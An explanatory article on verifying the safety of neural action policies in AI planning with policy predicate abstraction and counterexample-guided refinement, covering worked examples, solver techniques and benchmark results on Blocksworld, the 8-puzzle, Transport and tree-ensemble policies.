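# How Vinzent, Hoffmann and co-authors verify the safety of neural action policies with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

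## Proving a neural policy safe with hand-chosen predicates

A neural action policy is a neural network that picks an agent's next action from the current state of its surroundings. Researchers in AI planning train such policies because a trained network can make each decision quickly enough for real-time use. Training does not guarantee that a long series of these decisions will be safe, so safety verification tries to prove that no execution of the policy can lead from a permitted start state to an unsafe state.

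A group at Saarland University around Marcel Vinzent and Jörg Hoffmann has developed one method for verifying that a neural action policy is safe. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced the method, called policy predicate abstraction (PPA), and showed that it can prove policies safe when a person supplies suitable constraints on the state. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added a refinement loop that finds those constraints automatically.

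### The safety problem

A state assigns a value to each of finitely many state variables, and each variable is an integer between fixed bounds: the position of a tile, say, or the load of a truck. Operators describe how states change. An operator has an action label, a guard (a linear constraint that must hold before the operator applies) and an update that computes new values for some of the variables. Several operators can share a label. If their guards hold in different states, the action has different effects in different situations, so that "left" in a sliding-tile puzzle can move whichever tile is in the right place. If their guards hold in the same state, the action has several possible outcomes and the model leaves open which one occurs. This is non-determinism, and a safety proof has to cover every outcome, however unlikely. (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic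 Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, later took the probabilities into account.)

The policy π maps each state to one action label. In the 2022 paper, it is a fully connected feed-forward network with one input per state variable and one output per action, and it selects the action with the highest output. The hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network can select an action that cannot be executed in the current state. Execution then halts, which does not count as a safety violation. Later work added applicability filtering, which restricts the choice to executable actions.

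Fixing the policy π removes most of the transitions in the state space. The policy-restricted state space that remains contains a transition from state s to state s′ under label l only if π(s) = l. A start condition describes the possible start states, and an unsafety condition describes the forbidden states. The policy is safe if the policy-restricted state space has no path from a start state to a forbidden state.

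Verification faces two difficulties that compound each other. The first is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. A short formula for the start condition can stand for millions of start states, each with many non-deterministic continuations. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), a workshop paper that preceded the 2022 work of the same title, pointed out that statistical model checking, which samples executions, can handle random outcomes but needs an explicit list of start states. The second difficulty is the network itself. Running it on one state is easy, but deciding whether it picks a given action anywhere in a large set of states is hard, because every ReLU splits the problem into two cases. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 128 ReLUs, which give up to 2^128 combinations of cases, although many of them contradict each other.

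### Why an abstraction can prove safety

Predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi introduced in 1997 for conventional systems, groups states together instead of visiting them one by one. It starts from a set of predicates, which are linear constraints such as x ≤ 4 or x ≥ y that are true or false in each state. All concrete states that agree on every predicate form one abstract state. An abstract state A has a transition to an abstract state A′ if at least one concrete state in A has a transition to one in A′. An abstract state is a start state if it contains any concrete start state, and unsafe if it contains any concrete unsafe state.

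These definitions can produce abstract paths that match no real execution of the policy. But every real execution has a matching abstract path, obtained by replacing each state with the abstract state that contains it. So if the policy could reach an unsafe state from a start state, the abstraction would contain a path from a start abstract state to an unsafe one. If it contains no such path, the policy is safe.

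A policy can be safe even when its abstraction contains an unsafe path. Vinzent and colleagues illustrate their encoding with two variables x and y, each between 0 and 5, the single predicate x ≥ y, and an operator that applies when x ≥ y and lowers x by one. To this example we can add an invented policy that lowers x unless x = 3, when it waits and leaves everything unchanged. The only start state is x = 5, y = 1, and a state is unsafe if x < y. The policy brings x down to 3 and stays there, so it is safe. But the predicate x ≥ y puts the start state in the same abstract state as x = 1, y = 1, from which the policy steps to the unsafe state x = 0, y = 1. The abstraction therefore contains a spurious path, an unsafe path that no execution follows.

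The two predicates x ≥ 3 and y ≤ 1, used in place of x ≥ y, are enough to prove the policy safe. The start state falls into the abstract state where both constraints hold. That abstract state contains no unsafe states, and the policy could leave it only by lowering x from 3, which it never does.

Ordinary predicate abstraction would fail with the same two predicates because it leaves out the policy and therefore keeps the step from x = 3 to x = 2. PPA abstracts the policy-restricted state space, so it keeps a transition between two abstract states only if the policy's action can lead from a concrete state in the first to one in the second. Vinzent and colleagues build only the part of this abstraction that is reachable from the start condition.

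### The transition query

Most of the work in PPA goes into one kind of query, repeated many times. Given an abstract state A, a candidate successor A′ and an operator with label l, guard g and update u, the query is:

is there a concrete state s in A such that g holds in s, applying u to s gives a state in A′, and π(s) = l?

A state s that meets all these requirements is a witness for the abstract transition. In the example with the single predicate x ≥ y, the step from "true" to "false" requires x = y with x at least 1, which leaves five candidates, (1, 1) to (5, 5). If the policy lowers x in any of them, the abstraction has to include the transition.

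An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment satisfies a logical formula with arithmetic, can answer such a query. The formula contains the bounds on the variables, the truth values of the predicates before and after the step, the guard and the update. PPA adds an equation for every neuron's weighted sum, a case distinction for every ReLU, and the requirement that the network's output for l exceed every other output. The approach needs only a solver that can reason about the policy, so Jain, Cascioli and colleagues could later replace the network with an ensemble of decision trees in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

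Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, can in principle answer the full query, but the case distinctions make it far too slow. Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks, is much faster on them, but it treats its inputs as real numbers, whereas the state variables are integers. Vinzent and colleagues therefore combine Marabou with branch and bound. If the query has no solution over the reals, it has none over the integers, and the abstract transition does not exist. If Marabou returns an integer solution, the transition exists. If it returns a non-integer solution, the tool branches. For example, if Marabou returns x = y = 1.5, the network's output selects the action that lowers x at that point, but the point is not a state. The tool then repeats the query once with x ≤ 1 and once with x ≥ 2, and keeps splitting until it finds an integer solution or has ruled out every branch. This procedure gives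 exact answers without using Z3 to analyse the network.

Before involving the network, the tool runs two checks that take less computation. It uses Z3 to test whether the operator applies anywhere in A and whether it could lead to A′ under any policy. Finding the candidates for A′ is also a search problem, since n predicates have up to 2^n combinations of truth values. The tool prunes that search by working out which truth values the current abstract state and the operator force, and which predicates imply one another.

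Bounded model checking, the natural alternative, checks whether there is an unsafe path of length L. It encodes the whole path in one formula and increases L until it finds an unsafe path or runs out of time. Since the policy makes a decision at every step, the formula needs one copy of the network per step. For the network with 128 ReLUs, a path of ten steps means 1,280 case distinctions in a single query. A PPA query contains only one copy of the network, however long the paths are. PPA needs a great many queries, but it can prove safety for executions of any length, whereas bounded model checking on its own proves it only up to the largest L checked.

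### The 2022 experiments

Vinzent and colleagues had no established benchmarks, so they adapted four planning domains and trained the policies themselves. In Racetrack, a car steers around a small map. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, every move can fail, and each failure raises a cost counter for the block or tile involved. Some policies receive these counters as inputs (cost-aware) and others do not (cost-ignoring). In Transport, a truck carries 15 packages over a bridge on a road with 10 locations. For each benchmark, the group used deep Q-learning to train three networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, rewarding them for reaching goals and penalizing unsafe states. Each verification run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

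Vinzent and colleagues compared their method with a program that enumerates every state the policy can reach and with their own implementation of bounded model checking. The table gives the size of each problem, taken from their technical report on the benchmarks, and how far bounded model checking got. Where a cell has three values, they are for the networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer.

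| Benchmark | Start states | Unsafe if | Shortest unsafe path found | Longest path length checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 1,000 | the car has hit a wall | 3 / 3 / 3 | 12 / 11 / 7 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 202 | all blocks are on the table | none | 6 / 5 / 4 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 4,139 | all blocks are on the table | none | 5 / 5 / 4 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 4,900 | a certain tile is in a certain place | 2 / none / none | 7 / 3 / 0 |
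| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 4,900 | a certain tile is in a certain place | none | 3 / 3 / 0 |
| Transport | over 11.7 million | the truck crosses with more than one package | 1 / 1 / none | 2 / 1 / 0 |

Bounded model checking is good at finding short unsafe paths, though it took 20,548 seconds to find even a one-step path in Transport with the 32-neuron network. It makes little progress toward proving a policy safe. Enumeration handled each Racetrack policy in under a second but ran out of memory on everything else.

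PPA's results depend on the domain. In Blocksworld it proved every abstract start state safe, and therefore the whole policy. In the 8-puzzle it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe. It can give such partial results because it keeps building the abstraction after reaching an unsafe abstract state, so it can still prove other start states safe. The remaining 61 start states may be false alarms or real dangers, and the 2022 version of PPA cannot tell which because it can prove a policy safe but not unsafe. In Racetrack it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every value of every variable. The abstraction is then the same as the policy-restricted state space, so enumeration is the better tool.

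How well PPA scaled depended heavily on the solver. With Z3 alone, it finished in only a handful of settings. Running Marabou first and then Z3 helped, but not enough for PPA to scale. It scaled when branch-and-bound replaced Z3 for every query that involves the network. This exact version was only slightly slower than one that ignored the integer requirement.

The group used predicates that compare a single variable with a threshold, v ≥ c. They added these step by step, roughly halving the remaining intervals each time, until the predicates distinguished all values. As the number of predicates grows, the runtime typically falls to a minimum somewhere in the middle and then rises again. With few predicates, the abstract states are large, so each query covers a large region of the network's input space and the solver has more ReLU cases to consider. Adding predicates shrinks these regions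 and makes the abstraction more precise, so that it excludes states the policy never reaches. Eventually, the exponential growth in the number of abstract states outweighs both gains. But when Vinzent and Hoffmann ran deterministic Racetrack from a single start state in the 2021 study, the runtime eventually dropped as the predicates became very fine, because the policy reaches so few states.

PPA was slower than ordinary predicate abstraction on the same predicates when there were few of them. More surprisingly, it was faster when there were many, because the policy rules out so much of the state space that this saves more time than reasoning about the network takes. Vinzent and colleagues caution that this speedup depends on how small their networks are.

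The position of the minimum shows how much the results depended on the people who ran the experiments. In the two Blocksworld settings it lies at 40 and 56 per cent of the full predicate set, exactly where the predicates describe everything except the move costs. The group had decided to add the cost predicates last because they judged that costs matter least to safety. That judgement was sensible, but it was specific to Blocksworld, and someone had to make it before the tool ran. In 2023 Vinzent and colleagues called the manual choice of predicates the "central weakness" of the earlier result. Away from the minimum, PPA took a great deal of computation and was often infeasible, so a program that searched for good predicates by trial and error could easily spend all its time on bad ones.

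## How the 2023 algorithm finds predicates automatically

In the 2023 paper, Vinzent and colleagues let failed proofs determine the predicates. Their algorithm is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method that Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, described for conventional systems. It starts with no predicates at all and repeats four steps:

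1. Build the PPA for the current predicates, beginning from the start condition.
2. If the PPA contains no unsafe path, stop with the answer "safe".
3. Otherwise, take one unsafe path and test whether the policy can really follow it. If the test finds a real execution, stop with the answer "unsafe".
4. If the test finds none, add predicates that work towards ruling the path out, and return to step 1.

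Unlike the 2022 version, the loop can also prove a policy unsafe, because a successful test in step 3 produces an actual execution that ends in an unsafe state.

An invented example with one variable x, which runs from 0 to 9, can illustrate the whole loop. The action "reset" sets x to 0 and is always possible. The action "jump" adds 4 and is possible only if x ≤ 5. The start states are those with x ≤ 3, and a state is unsafe if x ≥ 6. The policy jumps when x ≥ 5 and otherwise resets. The policy is safe because, from every start state, it keeps resetting x to 0.

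With no predicates, all ten states form one abstract state. This abstract state contains both start states and unsafe states, so it is an unsafe path of length zero. No concrete state is both a start state and unsafe, so the path is spurious, and the tool adds the unsafety condition x ≥ 6 as its first predicate. The first round goes this way whenever all start states are safe. In the 2026 paper on probabilistic verification, Vinzent and colleagues skip this round by starting with the unsafety condition as the only predicate.

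The second abstraction has two abstract states, 0–5 and 6–9. In state 5 the policy jumps to 9, so the abstraction contains a jump from 0–5 to 6–9, with state 5 as its witness. All the start states lie in 0–5, so this one jump is an unsafe path.

### Two reasons why a path can be spurious

To test an unsafe path, the tool keeps the path's starting abstract state and its sequence of operators, and drops the abstract states in between. Several abstract paths can use the same operators, so a refinement based on the operators alone can affect more than one path.

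The first part of the test ignores the policy, so its queries contain no neural network and take little compute. Using Z3, the tool checks whether any start state in the chosen abstract state permits the first operator, then the first two, and so on, and finally whether the whole sequence can end in an unsafe state. If any check fails, the path is spurious in the ordinary sense, meaning that no sequence of concrete transitions can follow it to an unsafe state, whatever the policy does.

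This would happen in the example if the start condition were x ≤ 1. A jump from 0 or 1 leads to 4 or 5, neither of which is unsafe. The tool then computes the weakest precondition, which is the condition that must hold before the jump for x ≥ 6 to hold after it. This takes only a substitution. The jump replaces x with x + 4, so x ≥ 6 becomes x + 4 ≥ 6, or x ≥ 2. With x ≥ 2 as a new predicate, states 0 and 1 form their own abstract state. In both states, the policy only resets, so the proof is complete without any predicate about the policy's decisions.

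On a longer path, the tool repeats the substitution for each operator back to the start and adds every resulting constraint as a predicate. If an operator that adds 1 to x came before the jump, the tool would turn x ≥ 2 into x ≥ 1 and add that too. These predicates let the abstraction track one condition along the whole path. For instance, the jump can no longer lead from an abstract state in which x ≥ 2 is false to one in which x ≥ 6 is true.

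One such refinement does not always remove the path. If a spurious path with the same operators and the same failing condition survives, the cause must lie at an earlier step, and a later round finds it there. The faulty part gets shorter each time, so it disappears after finitely many rounds. In an earlier workshop paper, *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), Vinzent and Hoffmann mention a more aggressive variant that also carries back the guards of all the earlier operators and removes the faulty part in a single round. In preliminary experiments, this variant added too many irrelevant predicates and slowed the tool significantly.

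With the original start condition, x ≤ 3, the transitions do join up, because a single jump leads from 2 to 6 and from 3 to 7. The solver returns one such concrete path, say the one from 2, and the tool runs the policy on each state along it, which is easy because the states are now known. In state 2 the jump is possible but the policy resets instead, so the path is an example of policy-induced spuriousness. The abstraction contains the jump only because state 2 shares an abstract state with state 5, where the policy does jump.

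### Separating the state from its witness

The policy's decision boundary separates the states where the policy picks the action from those where it does not. The loop approximates this boundary with constraints on single variables, in one of two ways. Using the policy's choice itself as a predicate, such as "the policy picks jump here", would be more direct and would divide the abstract state exactly along the boundary. Weakest preconditions would work for such a predicate as they do for any guard. But each one would contain the whole network and so add another copy of it to the transition queries, and Vinzent and Hoffmann point out that queries with several networks quickly become infeasible.

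Concretization exclusion separates s, the state that the concrete path reached, from all other states. For each variable v, it adds the predicates v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1, where s(v) is the value of v in s. In theory the single predicate "not s" would be enough, but the implementation accepts only individual linear constraints without "equal" or "not equal".

Witness splitting separates s only from the witness w of the abstract transition. For each variable v whose value differs between s and w, it adds v < w(v) if s(v) is smaller than w(v), and v > w(v) if s(v) is larger. Suppose s is x = 2, y = 7 and w is x = 5, y = 7. Witness splitting adds only x < 5, whereas concretization exclusion adds x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3, y ≤ 6 and y ≥ 8.

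If the policy leaves the path only after several steps, the tool uses weakest preconditions to carry the new constraints back to the start, as it does for ordinary spuriousness. For example, a split at x ≤ 4 after a jump also yields x ≤ 0 before it. Every predicate applies to the whole state space, not just to the abstract state that prompted it, so unnecessary predicates can increase the number of abstract states everywhere.

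The table shows both methods on the one-variable example, assuming that the solver returns start state 2 in the second round.

| Refinement | Predicates added | Abstract states afterwards | Remaining unsafe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, either method | x ≥ 6 | 0–5, 6–9 | jump from 0–5 |
| Second, witness splitting | x ≤ 4 | 0–4, 5, 6–9 | none |
| Second, concretization exclusion | x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3 | 0–1, 2, 3–5, 6–9 | jump from 3–5 |
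| Third, concretization exclusion | x ≤ 2, x ≥ 4 | 0–1, 2, 3, 4–5, 6–9 | none |

Witness splitting finishes after two refinements because its cut at the witness happens to coincide with the decision boundary, which puts all the start states on the side where the policy resets. Concretization exclusion isolates state 2 but leaves start state 3 together with the witness, state 5, so it also has to exclude state 3 and needs three refinements.

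The difference in the number of refinements is partly luck. If the solver had returned start state 3 first, concretization exclusion would have added x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 4 immediately and also finished after two refinements. Witness splitting depends instead on which witness is chosen. If the policy jumped from x = 4 upwards, both 4 and 5 could be witnesses. A cut at 4 would complete the proof, while a cut at 5 would leave state 4 grouped with the start states and require another round.

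On the group's benchmarks, every predicate the loop adds amounts to a comparison of one variable with a threshold, v ≥ c. The hand-chosen predicates of 2022 had the same form, so on these benchmarks the loop automates the choice of variables and thresholds. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) later observed, in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, that witness splitting could use only one of the variables that differ between the two states, with a threshold anywhere between its two values, and the loop would still be guaranteed to end. This leaves room for better approximations of the decision boundary.

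### Testing one path at a time

The policy test checks only one concrete path, even though many may use the same operators, so it can miss a real counterexample. Suppose the policy in the example jumps whenever x ≥ 3. It is now unsafe, because it jumps from start state 3 to 7. In the second round, the solver may still return the path from 2 to 6. The policy resets in state 2, so the tool treats this path as spurious and refines the abstraction, even though the same jump from state 3 is a real violation.

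States 3, 4 and 5 can all serve as witnesses, and which one is chosen affects how soon the tool finds the violation. If the first witness is 3, witness splitting adds x ≤ 2. State 3 is then the only start state in its abstract state, and the next test shows that the policy does jump there. In the worst case, the witnesses are 5, then 4, then 3, and the solver returns start state 2 every time. The tool then misses the violation in the first three rounds and finds it in the fourth.

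An exact test would determine whether the policy follows the operators from any of the start states in the abstract state. The formula for this needs one copy of the network per step, the same growth that limits bounded model checking, and Vinzent and colleagues deliberately avoided it in 2023. In their 2026 paper, checking paths against the policy took up almost all the time spent analysing counterexamples in the Transport domain. But that analysis took at most 21 per cent of the total running time on those instances, so such checks need not be prohibitively slow.

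The test can ignore the abstract states in the middle of the path, but its start state must lie in the first one. In the run with concretization exclusion, for example, the unsafe path that remains after the second refinement starts in 3–5. If the solver could choose any start state, it might return 2 again. The policy would reset there as before, the tool would add the predicates x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3, which it already has, and the loop could repeat forever.

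### Why the loop ends with a correct answer

Overlooking a violation delays the answer but cannot make it wrong. The tool reports "unsafe" only after it has run the policy along a concrete path from a start state to an unsafe one, and "safe" only when the abstraction, which contains a match for every real execution, has no unsafe path. Vinzent and colleagues also prove a completeness theorem, which states that the loop reaches one of these two answers after finitely many rounds from any initial set of predicates. This holds because the state space is finite and each refinement separates at least two states that previously shared an abstract state.

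The proof relies on how the steps of an abstract path connect. Each step has a witness, and the state it leads to must lie in the same abstract state as the next step's witness, but the two need not be identical. If a refinement puts them in different abstract states, it has separated two states, which is what had to be proved.

Suppose all the links survive. At the step where the test failed, the tool chose a constraint that distinguishes the state on the concrete path from the witness. For ordinary spuriousness, this is the guard or unsafety condition that the witness satisfies and the concrete state does not. For policy-induced spuriousness, it comes from concretization exclusion or witness splitting. The weakest preconditions carry this difference back step by step, along both the concrete path and the chain of witnesses, to the start. The first state on the concrete path and the first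 witness must therefore differ on one of the new predicates, although they shared an abstract state before the refinement.

This argument needs witnesses that are actual states, which is what the branch-and-bound search around Marabou supplies.

The theorem does not bound the running time. The loop starts with one abstract state and every refinement adds at least one more, so a problem with N states needs at most N − 1 refinements, or nine in the example. This bound is too large to be useful in Transport, which has millions of start states. If the loop needed that many refinements, enumeration would be the better tool, as it was in Racetrack. A single round can also take very long because every transition query still has to handle the network's ReLU cases. In the 2023 experiments, the loop with witness splitting exceeded its 12-hour limit on 7 of 27 problem instances.

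### Making each round cheaper

The loop starts with very few predicates, and PPA was slow in such cases in the 2022 experiments. The loop also needs a new abstraction in every round. Vinzent and colleagues reduced the computation in two ways.

Refinement requires only one unsafe path, so the tool can stop building the abstraction as soon as it finds such a path. It uses greedy best-first search, which always expands the abstract state with the smallest estimated distance to the unsafety condition among those reached but not yet expanded. The estimate is a Hamming distance, the number of predicates whose truth value differs from the value that the unsafety condition implies. The count excludes predicates whose value the condition does not determine. In the example, the unsafety condition x ≥ 6 implies that the predicate x ≥ 6 is true and the predicate x ≤ 4 is false. The abstract state 0–4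 differs on both predicates, so its distance is 2. State 5 has distance 1, and 6–9 has distance 0.

This estimate is crude, and in Transport it gives no guidance. Vinzent and Hoffmann note that the unsafety condition there is a single flag, so the distance shows only whether an abstract state is already unsafe. A poor estimate slows the search but does not affect the answer, because the search still explores every reachable abstract state if it finds no unsafe path. For a safe policy, the tool therefore has to build the complete reachable abstraction once, in the final round. The group knew of no earlier work that used heuristic search inside CEGAR for verification.

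The other improvement is to reuse the results of transition queries from earlier rounds. Refinement only divides abstract states into smaller ones, so if an action has no transition from A to A′, it has none from any part of A to any part of A′, and the tool can skip those queries. If a transition did exist, the tool checks whether its witness and the resulting state lie in the two parts under consideration. If they do, the transition still exists and no query is needed. Otherwise, the tool queries the solver.

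In the example, witness splitting adds x ≤ 4. The tool can then immediately rule out a jump from 0–4 to 5, because the policy had no jump that stayed within 0–5. The policy had a jump from 0–5 to 6–9, but its witness, 5, is no longer in 0–4. The tool therefore needs a new query for the jump from 0–4 to 6–9. The query finds no such jump, which removes the last unsafe path.

Reusing results can also change which predicates the loop adds, because an old witness that remains valid determines where witness splitting cuts next. Vinzent and Hoffmann use this to explain why the tool solved one problem instance faster, and with fewer policy-related refinements, when they switched reuse off.

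## What the tool proved, and for which policies and domains

By the completeness theorem, the loop eventually reaches a verdict. To find out how often it does so within 12 hours, Vinzent and colleagues ran it on the 2022 benchmarks, leaving out Racetrack because enumeration already handles it. That left nine tasks, with six in Blocksworld, two in the 8-puzzle and one in Transport. Each task had networks of the same three sizes as in 2022, for a total of 27 policies. With witness splitting and 4 GB of memory, the loop proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The table gives the verdicts and the running times in seconds.

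| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | safe, 9 | safe, 13 | safe, 82 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | safe, 255 | safe, 281 | safe, 5,934 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | safe, 29,156 | undecided | undecided |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 370 | safe, 604 | safe, 25,082 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 2,413 | safe, 1,324 | undecided |
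| 8 blocks, cost-aware | unsafe, 169 | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | unsafe, 281 | safe, 39,868 | safe, 42,286 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | unsafe, 8,039 | undecided | undecided |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 | unsafe, 64 | unsafe, 1 |

Wider networks usually take longer to verify. Going from 32 to 64 neurons per layer multiplied the running time by 21 for the cost-ignoring policies with six blocks, and by more than 40 for the cost-aware policies with four blocks. But with six blocks, the cost-aware policy with 32 neurons per layer took about half as long as the one with 16. Cost-aware policies are harder to verify than cost-ignoring ones of the same width, presumably because their decisions can depend on more variables.

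All the violations were between one and four steps from the start, but the group's own bounded model checking had not found some of them in 2022. In Transport, the loop took 1.4 seconds to find a one-step violation by the 64-neuron policy that bounded model checking had failed to find in 12 hours.

The 20 successful runs ended with between 12 and 128 predicates, after 3 to 72 rounds. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with exceptions such as the two 8-puzzle proofs, which needed 123 and 128. With the widest networks, the loop could run out of time well below that limit. On the cost-ignoring policy with eight blocks and 64 neurons per layer, it completed only five rounds and collected 14 predicates. Queries about the network are slowest when there are so few predicates.

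Most refinements did not address the policy's decisions. In the 8-puzzle proof that took 72 rounds, only 14 dealt with policy-induced spuriousness, since the loop first had to build a sensible abstraction of the puzzle itself. In Transport, by contrast, 20 of the 22 rounds for the 32-neuron policy dealt with policy-induced spuriousness. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the loop went through start states one by one until it reached the one from which the violation is real.

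They also measured what each part of the algorithm contributes:

- **Refinement method.** Concretization exclusion was faster than witness splitting on 11 policies, mostly easy ones, but it failed to finish on three that witness splitting proved safe.
- **Heuristic search.** Without it, the loop settled seven fewer policies. On the unsafe policy with eight blocks, it cut the time from 28,757 seconds to 169.
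- **Reuse of earlier query results.** This helped in 17 of the 20 successful runs, though often only slightly. In one it did harm: the proof for eight blocks took 20,036 seconds without reuse and 29,156 with it.

### The comparison with a general model checker

Vinzent and colleagues compared the loop with nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, by translating each network into constraints in nuXmv's input language. They ran six of its algorithms, five of which can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe. Explicit predicate abstraction with refinement, nuXmv's closest counterpart to the loop, did not finish on any of the 27 policies.

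nuXmv did much better at finding violations. At least one of its algorithms found a violation in each of the six unsafe policies. On the three policies outside Transport, its fastest algorithm took 17, 8 and 811 seconds, while the loop took 281, 169 and 8,039. On the three Transport policies, the loop was 11 to 189 times faster.

nuXmv is not built for neural networks, so it has to treat every ReLU as an ordinary case distinction. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the refinement loop and how much from Marabou, the solver it uses. Marabou probably accounts for much of it, because in 2022 PPA finished in only a handful of settings when it used Z3 alone. No competing tool in the experiments was both designed for neural networks and able to prove safety over executions of any length.

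### Policies that are safe because they stall

In these experiments, execution stopped whenever a policy chose an action it could not execute. A policy that gets stuck this way before reaching an unsafe state therefore counts as safe, although that is not what a user wants a safety proof to mean.

Applicability filtering removes this loophole by letting the policy choose only among executable actions, so it halts only if there are none. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extended the tool to filtered policies and re-examined the same 27 networks.

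The filter makes every transition query harder. Without it, the policy picks action l if l scores higher than each other action l′. With it, each l′ must either score lower than l or be inapplicable. An action l′ is inapplicable only if the guard of every operator with that label fails, and a guard fails if any one of its constraints does. Marabou accepts such conditions only as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of constraints. If l′ has four operators with three constraints each, there are 3^4 = 81 ways for all four guards to fail, and the list needs an entry for each.

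Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid this growth by writing a separate condition for each operator, which requires that either l scores higher than l′ or one of the operator's three constraints fails. This replaces the list of 82 entries with four lists of four. The meaning is the same because, if l does not score higher, the four conditions together force every guard to fail.

The tool shortens the lists further by removing alternatives whose truth value already follows from the abstract state. If an operator cannot apply anywhere in the abstract state, its guard fails and the tool can drop the corresponding condition. The tool also checks individual constraints against the bounds on their variables. For example, if x and y are both at most 2, x + y ≥ 5 can never hold. Finally, the tool lets constraints that differ only in their constant share one auxiliary variable inside Marabou, but this made little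 difference.

With a direct encoding that lacked these improvements, the tool settled only 7 of the 27 policies. Writing one condition per operator raised this to 17, and using all the improvements together raised it to 18. On the 16-neuron cost-aware policy with four blocks, the running time fell from 41,459 seconds to 40.

Vinzent and Hoffmann describe the result as close to the performance without filtering. That is fair for the small tasks, but with six blocks the filter still slowed verification considerably. The 16-neuron cost-ignoring policy took 98 seconds without the filter and 22,756 seconds with it. Four Blocksworld policies that the tool could prove safe without the filter became undecided with it.

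With the filter, the tool proved 8 policies safe and 10 unsafe, and left 9 undecided. In the 8-puzzle, the cost-ignoring policies with 32 and 64 neurons per layer were both proved safe in 2023, but are unsafe once the filter stops them from stalling. The earlier proof for the 64-neuron policy finished 15 minutes before the 12-hour limit with reuse of query results, and 6 minutes before it without. When Vinzent and Hoffmann repeated the unfiltered verification, it timed out. Two cost-aware 8-puzzle policies that had been undecided were also unsafe with the filter. In Blocksworld, no verdict changed from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

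The group had trained all these networks without the filter. When the filter blocks a network's first choice, the network has to act on another choice, which it never had to do during training. The new verdicts show that the 8-puzzle policies were safe because they stalled, but they are not evidence of how a policy trained with the filter would behave.

Vinzent and Hoffmann also changed the safety property to a reach-avoid property. Execution now stops at the goal, and only an unsafe state reached before then counts as a violation. To check this property, the tool only needs to add "the goal does not hold" to every guard and to the unsafety condition. The new property changed none of the verdicts and added little running time.

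A policy can be safe without ever reaching its goal, and Jain and colleagues reported that the 8-puzzle and Transport policies never reach theirs. The results for the 18 Blocksworld policies are therefore more meaningful. In 2023, the tool proved 12 of them safe and one unsafe. With the filter, it proved 8 safe and one unsafe.

### Decision trees in place of networks

If reasoning about the network takes most of the verification time, another kind of policy may be easier to verify. Jain and colleagues tried tree ensembles. A decision tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds the numbers from several trees to get a score for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score.

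For these policies, Jain and colleagues replaced Marabou with Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only upper and lower bounds on single variables, but a transition query may contain a constraint such as y = x + 1. They therefore encode the constraint as extra trees, one for each combination of values that violates it. Each tree subtracts a penalty from the score of the action being checked, large enough that the policy cannot select the action for that combination. Any solution Veritas finds must then satisfy the constraint. If x and y range from 0 to 3, 13 of the 16 combinations violate y = x + 1, so the encoding adds 13 trees. The number of added trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, but the constraints in these tasks involve few variables. Similar penalties on inapplicable actions implement the filter.

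Real-valued variables have infinitely many values, so listing the violations is impossible. But an ensemble gives the same scores to all states that lie between the same thresholds, so penalizing each combination of intervals that contains no solution is enough.

The tree ensembles learned by imitating neural policies. For the tasks with integer variables, Jain and colleagues recorded the neural policy's scores on runs from 5,000 random start states, then fitted ensembles of 5 to 30 trees using gradient boosting and random forests. They discarded any ensemble that reached an unsafe state in simulation and chose those with the highest reward from the rest. The chosen ensembles nearly always took the same action as the neural policies and reached the goal about as often, except in some of the new Beluga tasks.

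With one exception, the ensembles were faster to verify than the networks they imitated, often by orders of magnitude. The next table compares their verification times, in seconds, for the 64-neuron Blocksworld policies without filtering. For the networks, it gives the faster of the 2023 and 2024 runs where both finished. The times for trees come from *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, in which Schubert and Höller reran PPA on the same ensembles in 2026 and compared it with their own method. A dash means that the run exceeded its limits.

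| Task | Network, PPA | Boosted trees, PPA | Random forest, PPA | Boosted trees, symbolic search | Random forest, symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 14 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 25,082 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | 613 | 58 | 19 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | – | 3,153 | 2,118 | 138 | 12 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | – | 12,140 | – | 1,459 | – |
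| 8 blocks, cost-aware | – | – | – | – | 10 |

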